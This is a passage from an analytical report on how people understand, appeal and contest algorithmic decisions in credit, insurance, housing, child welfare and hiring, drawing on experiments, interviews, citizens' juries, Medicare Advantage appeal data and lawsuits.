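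In the first experiment, 100 people worked with two kinds of feedback from the employer. One was a counterfactual, which gave skill ratings that would have got the student the internship. The other ranked the three most important skills, similar to the main reasons American lenders give when they refuse an application. In some cases, the timetable allowed the student to reach the counterfactual's ratings in two semesters. In others, the courses needed to reach them took three semesters, although a two-semester route to the internship existed.

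| Result | Counterfactual | Ranked reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted when they reapplied | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, timetable fits the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, timetable conflicts with it | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Preferred by participants | 74% | 26% |

About the same share of students were accepted with counterfactuals as with ranked reasons. But when the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, most people followed the counterfactual anyway, and roughly nine in ten of the successful plans took the full three semesters. With ranked reasons, about half of the successful plans took that long. The ranked reasons left people to work out their own plan, so they could skip an important skill if the course came too late.

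Participants still preferred the counterfactual by almost three to one, mainly because it was specific. The question may have favoured the counterfactual, because the researchers showed both kinds of feedback without the timetable, where the counterfactual caused problems.

Another experiment gave people two counterfactuals instead of one, which raised the acceptance rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for the list of ranked reasons. When one of the two suggested routes fitted the timetable, people found it and finished sooner than with the list. When neither fitted, they took an average of 2.95 semesters, compared with 2.36 with the list. Offering alternatives therefore helps if at least one suits the applicant's life, but the employer or bank usually can't know whether one does. In a separate experiment, a bar chart showing how much each skill mattered did no better than the plain list,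 although 76% preferred it.

Upadhyay and colleagues designed the conflicting timetables to expose this weakness, so the study can't show how often it would arise in practice. Ranked reasons may also work less well outside the experiment. The students' counsellors knew that raising any listed skill would help, whereas a borrower whose letter lists only "length of residence" can't improve it by taking a course.

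### Satisfaction as an audit measure

People tend to rate a process as fairer when it decides in their favour. This is a problem for an audit that asks people how fair they found a decision, although such a survey would be cheap and researchers have already developed questions for it, for example in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Yurrita and colleagues cite two studies for the effect, including Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, which gave people favourable or unfavourable outcomes in a crowdsourcing setting. They say the effect has obscured the influence of other things that might make a process seem fair, and they used an invented borrower partly to reduce it.

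Suppose approved applicants rate the fairness of a bank's process at 4.5 out of five and refused applicants rate it at 2.5, however the bank treats them. A bank that approves 90% of applicants will average 4.3, and one that approves half will average 3.5. The second bank would look much less fair even if it treated applicants the same way as the first. It could also raise its score by approving people who can't afford the loan.

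An auditor can avoid this by surveying only refused applicants, but their ratings may still depend more on how reassuring the letter is than on whether it helps them. In the FCA experiment, the explanation most people found sufficient was the one with the decision rule, which also left them worst at spotting flawed reasoning. If audits rewarded satisfaction, banks would have a reason to choose that explanation.

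Ratings still show how people feel the organisation treated them. If refused applicants say that nobody listened, the organisation has something to fix even if every refusal was correct. But their answers can't establish whether the refusals were correct, or whether the applicants could have recognised a wrong one.

Auditors can test that ability directly by giving people a mix of correct and incorrect decisions and counting how many of each they challenge. They need both counts. In the FCA's set of five applications, someone who challenged every refusal without reading the explanation would have scored 80%, close to the best group's average of 82% and above the 75% of the group that saw the rule. For recourse, auditors can similarly test whether people can use the advice to get approved, and how long it takes them.

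Comprehension questions are easier to write, but a good score on them doesn't guarantee good judgement. The FCA's participants answered one after judging the applications. About 85% of those who had seen the rule could identify the most important factor, debt-collection accounts, compared with 67% of those who had seen only the data list. Yet those who had seen the rule were 18 percentage points less likely to object when the algorithm had refused someone on that factor alone.

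## Interviews, workshops and citizens' juries with affected people

In the experiments on explanations and appeals, researchers decided beforehand what could be wrong with a decision and what the applicant would read about it. In interviews and workshops, people can object to a question as well as answer it. But the groups are small, so a count such as 19 out of 32 is weak evidence about claimants or applicants in general.

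### A warning letter about a holiday let

Amsterdam designed a model to help enforce its limits on holiday lets. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported an address, the model would estimate the probability that the owner was letting it illegally, and civil servants would then decide whether to investigate. The city proposed the model in 2019 but had not put it into use by January 2024.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews built around this model with 21 people who had let out their own homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. (Yurrita also led the experiment about Kim's refused loan.) Each interviewee read a fictional letter, addressed to them by name, saying that the city had found they were letting their home illegally and could fine them up to €21,750. The letter gave them six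 weeks to object by telephone.

All the interviewees wanted to know why the model had flagged them. An information sheet listed the facts that had raised their score, with a weight for each, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5". Most Americans in the Consumer Reports survey wanted such a list, but the interviewees found it of little use. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." They wanted to know which rule they had broken and what evidence the city had, neither of which was on the list.

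How interviewees would respond to the warning depended on the facts. An owner who had broken the rules would accept it if the city showed some evidence, and one with a licence could send it in. An owner who had never let the home would have to prove that no letting had taken place. Some interviewees started to question the model itself, but only in that last situation. Those who knew little about AI were mostly not interested in how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information in an objection. People with more technical knowledge asked about privacy and biased data, and those who had worked on AI fairness would also challenge the weights and the way the city had developed the model.

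Interviewees at every level of knowledge also objected that the city might have no legal right to use AI for this purpose, and that the policy behind the decision might not support it. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wanted to contest a system's goal or the idea of automating the decision. None of these objections fits Freiesleben and colleagues' definition of contestation, in which a decision is wrong by the deployer's own standards.

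The interviewees also wanted help. They generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen, rather than what one called a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". Many asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who could question the city for them. Some would join with others who had received the same letter. Twenty owners who compare letters may notice that the model keeps making the same mistake, which would be hard to see from one case.

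The participants agreed that correcting the model's errors was not their job. One wanted staff to challenge the model before any letter went out, and another wanted the city to contact the owner first and discuss the reasons for the flag. A few thought that a wrongly accused owner should be compensated for the time spent objecting. One said the city should take responsibility even if a contractor had built the model. These measures all need staff, and Yurrita and colleagues warn that the resources a city saves on first decisions may not be enough to handle appeals, especially if the model works badly.

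The study probably makes people look more interested in the system than they would be in real life. A few interviewees said they wouldn't have read the information sheet if the interview hadn't required it, and some thought of their objections to the model only while reading it. The researchers found interviewees through housing websites, posters at their own institution and personal contacts, and all 21 had university degrees. People less used to official letters might want more help and less information.

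### Asking for an exception

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) use "negotiability" to mean a person's ability to ask for a decision to be changed even when her file is accurate and the refusal follows the rules. The team, mostly from Google and the polling company Ipsos, held five three-hour workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and identifying suspects.

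Suppose Marta's €8,000 debt were real, and she had borrowed the money for hospital bills after her child fell out of a tree, an accident that one American participant brought up. She would have no error to report and might need years to pay off the debt, so she could only ask the bank to consider the accident and make an exception. This is close to what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, but such evidence has to show that she would repay. Participants also wanted decision-makers to take a chance on people who couldn't yet prove themselves. A British participant would ask an employer for a month's trial and accept losing the job if it went badly.

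Some participants liked that people are inconsistent. An American had noticed that calling a credit card company at eleven and again at one could produce two different answers. A German worried that if every employer used the same AI system, it wouldn't matter whether he sent a hundred applications or a thousand. They saw a second decision-maker with different criteria as a safeguard that a highly consistent system would remove.

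Negotiation can favor people with personal connections. One participant's example of the human element was a bank manager in the Old West who lends to a man because he knows the family. Applicants whose families the manager doesn't know would be better off with a fixed rule. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that institutions automate decisions partly to prevent such unfairness.

Participants disagreed about how much explanations matter, and sometimes contradicted themselves. One American would accept the most accurate credit system without an explanation, as long as they could appeal and discuss the score with someone, because they doubted they would understand the explanation. The same person elsewhere insisted on being taken through how a system had reached its result. In the stroke discussions, people stressed accuracy and speed, and a Finn remarked that a good explanation is little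 comfort to someone already in a casket. But several people who imagined being among the 5% that a 95% accurate system gets wrong said they would rather have transparency. A few preferred a less accurate system because they expected officials to trust it less, which would make its decisions easier to overturn.

The voting procedure varied between workshops, so Woodruff and colleagues published no vote counts, and readers cannot tell how common each view was.

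### Two juries and four decisions

The UK's 2019 citizens' juries published their votes. A citizens' jury is a cross-section of the public that spends several days hearing and questioning expert witnesses before voting on a policy question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) commissioned two juries, together with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester, while it was writing guidance on how to explain AI decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry, each with 18 members who received £500 for five days. The organisers matched them to the English population by age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, and to national survey results on how comfortable people were with automated decisions.

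The jurors chose among three imaginary systems for each of four decisions. These were diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job candidates, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. A "full explanation" meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, while a "partial" one showed which facts were important but not how they affected the result. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* gives the systems' accuracy figures.

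| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors overwhelmingly put accuracy first in medicine. In recruitment most chose the compromise between accuracy and explanation, and in criminal justice they split, with the fullest explanation slightly ahead. The accuracy figures were the same for all four decisions, so the kind of decision clearly mattered here.

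Jurors gave mostly practical reasons for choosing accuracy in medicine. They said that a correct diagnosis saves lives, that a well-matched kidney isn't wasted, and that doctors don't usually explain how they reached a diagnosis. Some thought an explanation would be of limited use because patients couldn't change the medical facts behind the decision. On kidneys, the Coventry jury noted: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That is true of the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who is passed over may well want to know why, and the jurors seem to have thought less about her. The few jurors who chose a partial explanation in the medical cases thought it might help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of a transplant.

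In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. They wanted rejected candidates to get feedback that would help them next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could show an offender what to work on and help people detect bias. Some also doubted that software could judge whether anyone would reoffend. Jurors who preferred accuracy in criminal justice pointed to public safety and to how much an offender's future depended on the right decision.

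When jurors asked for explanations, they were therefore often asking for recourse. They valued an explanation more when the person receiving it could act on it. Yet the system most of them chose for recruitment might not give candidates an explanation they could act on. One juror pointed out that it could tell a candidate she had failed to meet the essential criteria without telling her which one.

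The recruitment vote is also the least reliable of the four. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the compromise, while the Manchester jury gave each system six votes. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, so a third jury might have voted differently from both.

The choice of witnesses may have influenced how jurors compared medicine with the other decisions. A patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association spoke about the medical cases, and one juror voted for accuracy after hearing that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors made the diagnosis. Recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts spoke about the other two decisions. No witness described what it was like to be rejected for a job without being given a reason. The ICO also concedes that people may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation, and that the juries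 may have heard too favourable an account of some systems' accuracy.

After five days of discussion, the 36 jurors held a more qualified view than respondents to the 2024 UK survey. About a quarter of the respondents wanted an explanation every time, but according to the ICO, none of the jurors did. Only one juror thought that AI decisions needed explaining where a human wouldn't normally explain.

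The jurors and Woodruff's participants were members of the public. Neither team set out to recruit people whom an employer's software had rejected or whose treatment an insurer had refused to cover. Researchers studying child welfare and homelessness services have come closer to reaching people with direct experience.

### Whether to use the system at all

Many American child-welfare agencies use models to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The models typically predict future trouble from records of earlier reports, and some also use criminal, health or benefits data. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops about such tools with 83 people, including families involved with the system, agency employees and service providers. The participants' discomfort with algorithms came in significant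 part from their general distrust of the existing system, which better explanations of the models would do little to change.

Explanations can also frighten people. Slides by one of the researchers, Chouldechova (2020), *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, describe how participants reacted to offering home visits to young mothers. They approved of the offer, but saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one-in-five chance of having their child removed, and as a bigger threat if the chance was four in five. They wholly opposed mentioning a statistical tool. Brown and colleagues nevertheless recommend greater transparency and better communication. An agency that follows this advice would have to tell a mother about the tool without making the offer of help sound like the first step towards taking her child.

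Brown's team worked with an agency that was developing a model. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked, in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, whether such models should exist. Their seven online workshops had 35 participants, mostly parents and caseworkers; 14 described themselves as parents affected by the system. Of the 32 who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. One mother said she had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency had then investigated her and removed her child. In her view, parents already had to fight the agency and would now have to fight a computer system too.

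Participants suggested many changes that a better model would not provide. Some wanted money to go directly to families, and some wanted to abolish the child-welfare system altogether. Others wanted to use the data to evaluate the agencies. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that if a family has had six open cases, the agency has failed to help it six times, so the records measure the system rather than the parents. Several participants wanted families to help decide which technologies agencies adopt.

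Not everyone agreed. One official thought that a model with the right data could reduce caseworkers' personal bias while larger reforms were under way. Some participants who opposed using models to choose whom to investigate would use them to decide who should get help with childcare or housing, though others feared that this would bring more families under surveillance. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites earlier research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

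The results were probably more critical because the researchers recruited thirteen people through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. But one participant suspected that the models' inventors had set up the study to prepare answers for sceptics, so people who distrusted agencies even more may have stayed away. The researchers excluded children, and only one participant had been in foster care. These agencies exist to protect children, who might worry more than parents do about abuse that a caseworker fails to investigate.

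Homeless people raised a similar objection to a housing model. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a US county that had used the model for over two years. The county has homes for fewer than half of the people who need them. For each applicant, the model predicts three risks over the next 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, a stay in a mental hospital funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking. It combines these into a score from one to ten, and a higher score improves the person's chance of housing.

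The researchers interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five people from non-profit services. They presented each design choice in comic strips, with a blank panel where participants could propose their own, and then showed what the county had done. Some participants rejected the idea of ranking people at all because they believed everyone has a right to a home. Others accepted that scarce housing might require a ranking but objected to the county's criteria. One formerly homeless man thought the county seemed to favour people who caused problems for others over those who were suffering inwardly. A service provider thought the predicted events measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people.

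An ordinary accuracy test could not settle that dispute, because an auditor would compare the predictions with hospital and jail records. A model that matched those records perfectly would still give a low score to someone who suffered without going to a hospital or jail.

### Which records count

Participants in the child-welfare workshops often wanted agencies to collect less data, or to use less of what they had. Government records contain more about poor families because these families use more public services, so asking for help can raise a family's risk score. One parent said communities hide their struggles for this reason. Participants objected to models that use postcodes or demographic details, which they thought would punish parents for where they lived. They also wanted strict rules to stop agencies from collecting data for one purpose and using it for another.

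Homeless people and the staff who worked with them worried more about what the records left out. The formerly homeless man once went to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him for the third time. Someone who avoids hospitals after such an experience has fewer visits on file, so the model may score him as lower risk. A county worker described the same problem with a person who goes to the emergency room every week, then moves into a tent and stops going. The person's health has probably got worse, but fewer visits look like an improvement in the records. Such errors are plausible, though Kuo and colleagues didn't test how often the model made them.

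More data would not necessarily solve the problem. The county had replaced an older questionnaire partly because it asked intrusive questions, including whether people had exchanged sex for money. A participant who had got housing through a questionnaire called themselves "a really good test taker", which suggests that it rewarded people who knew what to say. Several participants wanted staff to listen to a person's story as well as look at the numbers. Others wanted the county to use its records to match people with any service they qualified for, or to spare them from repeating a painful story to one official after another.

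Participants also disagreed about whether the model should consider race, which it doesn't use. A service provider asked how the county could call the process equitable if it ignored the discrimination that Black people face. Several homeless participants preferred a process that ignored demographics. One of them, who was African American, said that race was not a big deal because "everybody has their battles". An auditor who consulted only service providers would have missed this view.

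### Being heard, and being helped in time

Service providers used to be able to discuss the old questionnaire with the county at least once a year and suggest new questions. They told Kuo and colleagues that these conversations stopped when the model was introduced. Homeless people gave detailed criticism of the model once the comic strips had explained its design choices, although a county worker had doubted that they would have much to say. All the participants wanted regular opportunities to comment. "They should be allowed to be heard," said one woman, noting that the county's staff get to go home and sleep at night.

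For an individual, being heard can simply mean reaching someone by phone. One woman had first become homeless as a young person leaving foster care. She was now ill, unable to work and at risk of losing her home again, but she feared that the county's records still described her old situation. She had called to update them and couldn't reach anyone. After the researchers showed her how the model used her records, she planned to send the county new medical documents. The explanation showed her what to correct before any decision, but it would be of little value if the county didn't read what she sent.

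Different groups wanted different things to happen faster. Jurors wanted fast stroke diagnoses at hours when no specialist was available, and many were surprised at how long people wait for their cases to reach court. In the child-welfare workshops, participants welcomed efficiency if it got families out of the system sooner, but not if it allowed the agency to investigate more of them. Homeless participants wanted help to come earlier. One said the county could end homelessness more effectively by taking in people who had only just lost their homes. A service provider complained that people had to live through the worst of life on the street before they scored high enough to get help.

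The holiday-let interviewees imagined an independent expert who would take their side. In the county, that role fell to frontline workers. They could run an alternative assessment or ask for an exception, but they said the county discouraged them from doing so. They also didn't know how the model calculated its scores. One worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored three out of ten. The worker asked the county to give him priority and had to work hard to get him any services at all, so a man with the same score whose worker didn't make that effort would have stayed at three.

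## What people do when they can appeal, complain or choose

Appeal records show what people do after a refusal, which may differ from what they tell pollsters or interviewers. Some of the best records come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, America's public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Almost all of its 33 million members need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to cover those services. If the insurer refuses, the patient or their doctor can appeal.

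### Refusals and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), but 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least partly. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

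These figures cover all refusals, whether or not the insurer used AI. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the published data don't show which ones, so it isn't possible to tell whether patients appeal AI-assisted refusals more often than others, or win those appeals more often. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI.

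KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which has the newest data, reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The analysis leaves out smaller insurers and, for appeals, urgent requests, and it weights insurers by membership, so its lower reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win since 2024. Insurers also don't have to report how many appeals they received, so there is no 2025 figure to compare with the 11.5% of refusals that people appealed in 2024.

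The reversal rate was lower in two other parts of the American system, at 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that when an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer in Medicare Advantage but not in the other two. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this automatic review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. A high reversal rate may therefore partly reflect a good appeals process as well as bad refusals.

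The best-known lawsuit over algorithm-assisted refusals is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023. Patients and bereaved families allege that UnitedHealth cut off post-hospital care that doctors considered necessary, using a program called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care. The complaint alleges an error rate of about 90%, based on how many refusals were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether the program was accurate. Refusal rates for post-hospital care vary widely between insurers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports an inspector general's finding that 19 Medicare Advantage organisations refused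 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, with individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests and has the average rates for 2024. Patients appeal 115 of the refusals and win 93 of those appeals. Nobody reviews the other 885. If all of those would have failed on appeal, the insurer would have reversed 9.3% of its refusals even if everyone had appealed. If all would have succeeded, it would have reversed 97.8%. With a for the share of refusals appealed and r for the share of appeals that succeed, the limits are

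a × r ≤ share of all refusals that an appeal would reverse ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The figure for all 1,000 cases would be 80.7% only if the appealed cases were typical. They may well be stronger than average, because doctors have little reason to spend time on an appeal they expect to lose. If only one in five of the other 885 would have succeeded, the overall figure would be 27%. But some people with strong cases don't appeal, perhaps because they are too ill or their doctor's office is too busy.

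The trend since 2019 suggests that many winnable cases still go unchallenged. The share of insurers' refusals that were appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. If people had already appealed nearly all the strong cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen noticeably. This evidence is only suggestive, because the kinds of treatment that insurers refuse may also have changed.

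Traditional Medicare, the government-run version, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. The last column is calculated from KFF's 2022 appeal figures for traditional Medicare, which are broken down by type of service.

| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
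| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Refusals of equipment look the worst when judged by the share of appeals that succeeded, but they were the least likely to be reversed because hardly anyone appealed. These refusals may have been wrong more often, or people may have appealed only the most obvious mistakes. To find out, an auditor would have to review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

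A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal. The patient may still have waited for care she was entitled to, but the remedy would then be a better request form, and a more accurate model might not help. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the refusal was right, either.

The same problem arises with credit files. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 randomly chosen consumers check their credit reports. About one in four found an error that might affect their score, and about four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change made. About one in five of the whole sample had an error corrected, but only slightly more than one in ten saw their credit score change. Anyone who saw only the disputes would know that most succeeded, but not how common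 such errors were. The study is old, and it counted errors in files like Marta's rather than wrong lending decisions.

### Whether few appeals mean little demand

If nearly nine in ten refusals go unchallenged, an insurer could argue that people like the idea of an appeal more than they need one, and that money for appeals would be better spent on making the first decision correctly. Some people have good reasons not to appeal. More than a quarter of the refusals in 2024 were partial, and a patient whose insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions may decide the other four aren't worth arguing about. Others may think the insurer is right, or agree with their doctor on a different treatment.

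But demand alone can't easily explain the differences between insurers. People appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, and CVS's members are unlikely to care twelve times as much about getting their treatment. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its refusals may differ in kind. Still, the gap suggests that how often people appeal depends heavily on what an insurer refuses and how it handles the refusal.

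Effort is another obstacle. KFF says appeals can be complicated and time-consuming for patients and providers. Even a free appeal uses a doctor's time, and a patient who needs treatment this week may gain little from winning next month. Some benefit claimants face a more basic obstacle. One claimant in Amnesty International's report couldn't open official letters.

Patients at least know that their insurer has refused something, but job applicants often don't know that software was involved. That is probably one reason New York City received only two complaints about hiring tools. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, 12.6% of the job seekers weren't sure whether an AI had ever evaluated them, and some of those who answered yes or no were probably guessing.

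Some people may also be afraid to complain. An applicant may want to apply to the same employer again, and a parent may not want to antagonise an agency that could take her child. These fears are plausible, but appeal statistics can't measure them, because someone too frightened to appeal looks the same in the data as someone who is satisfied.

Low use of appeals is a problem even if it doesn't show low demand. About 9% of refusals in Medicare Advantage were reversed in 2024, so the right to appeal didn't change the outcome of the other 91%. Appeals could still protect patients indirectly if insurers learned from the reversals and refused fewer requests, but the overall figures show little sign of that. Insurers refused 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. An organisation that relies on appeals to correct its mistakes will mostly correct them for people with the time,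 health and help to appeal.

Speed also matters to people with straightforward requests. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than nine in ten requests in full in 2024, and the large insurers' median response time in 2025 was about a day. If a person had to review every request, many patients might wait longer for approvals they would have received anyway.

### Choosing to talk to an AI

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm recruiting applicants in the Philippines for entry-level customer service jobs. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would review the interview and make the hiring decision.

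Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who had applied online and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office, where a human recruiter asked them which they wanted. In a follow-up survey, even among those who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% had chosen it, compared with 77% of those who expected to benefit.

Jabarian and Henkel think convenience may be a main reason why applicants chose the AI, since it was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation. The way the firm offered the choice may also have favored the AI. If an applicant didn't choose in time, the AI phoned her, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer she preferred. Someone already on the phone to the AI may have found it easiest to carry on.

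In the Philippines, a human made the decision whether applicants chose the AI or the human interviewer, so nobody had to give up a human decision to get a quick interview. Their choice therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the American job seekers' strong preference for systems in which a human decides. It does suggest that many people are happy to let an AI do part of the process when it saves them time.

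The applicants whom the firm assigned to the AI also did slightly better than those it assigned to a human.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI covered more topics in its interviews, which may have given recruiters more information. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the workers hired did not decline. In the survey, the two groups rated the fairness of their interviews similarly, and 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, so its results are less reliable than the hiring figures.

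About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. The AI also didn't make hiring faster. Among online applicants who got a job, those assigned to the AI were interviewed sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide, so applicants who chose the AI to save time may have waited longer for an answer. The median time from application to starting work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human.

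*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Applicants for a senior post might want to ask a human about the job. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm, which had no role in the analysis.

Offering a choice can harm some applicants. In the experiment, applicants who chose the AI had lower average scores than those who didn't on the language test (3.14 out of 6, against 3.37) and the analytical test (47.5 out of 100, against 49.8). An employer who noticed this could treat choosing the AI as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built with data from the experiment. In the model, applicants gain from having a choice if employers ignore what they chose. But if employers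 use that information, weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random, even when they know employers are using it. The opt-out from AI that was popular in the Consumer Reports survey could have a similar drawback if a company held it against the people who used it.

### Suing to see a score

In January 2026, two job applicants in the United States, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI to get a right that American borrowers already have. The company's customers include Microsoft, Bayer and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants without their knowledge and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers.

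The applicants argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that lets people see and dispute their credit files. The law also covers reports that employers buy to make hiring decisions. If the courts agree, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute any errors. As National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) explains, the applicants don't claim that the algorithm was biased. They could therefore win even if every impact ratio in a New York audit of the software were 1.0.

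In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency, because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide. The complaint, however, alleges that Eightfold also gathers data from online sources such as social media. In October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the legal theory as being tested.

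Two plaintiffs can't show how many applicants want to see their scores, and lawyers also have a financial reason to bring a class action. But the case would remove one obstacle to complaining, which is that applicants don't know what an employer's software has recorded about them. The data would probably be more useful to them than the score. Nearly everyone in the FCA's credit experiment caught the false fact, but they had the true details to compare it with. An applicant would have nothing to compare with a score of 2 out of 5, but she could notice if the data behind it included a job she never had.

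## Deployed systems whose test results and effects on people diverged

The applicants suing Eightfold want to see what its software recorded about them. Another company, pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, let university researchers study 4.2 million applications made by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022, and agreed not to edit or veto their findings. pymetrics had already published its own analysis, which found no racial gap large enough to invite scrutiny under American employment law. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) got the same result when they pooled all the applications, but a very different one when they analyzed each position separately.

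### A pooled ratio that passed

Applicants played 12 or 16 pymetrics games that measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The company trained each model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of a client's current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 out of 1 got the label "do not recommend". The employer made the final decision, but positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so a human was unlikely to look at an application with that label.

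Across all 1,746 positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. This gives an impact ratio of 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply that rule to each job separately, so the researchers recalculated the ratio for every position where at least 30 members of a group had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because some of the hundreds of positions would fail this test by chance, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

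| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

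Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions that failed. The models would have recommended 11,513 more of these applications if they had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, a gap of about 29 percentage points on average.
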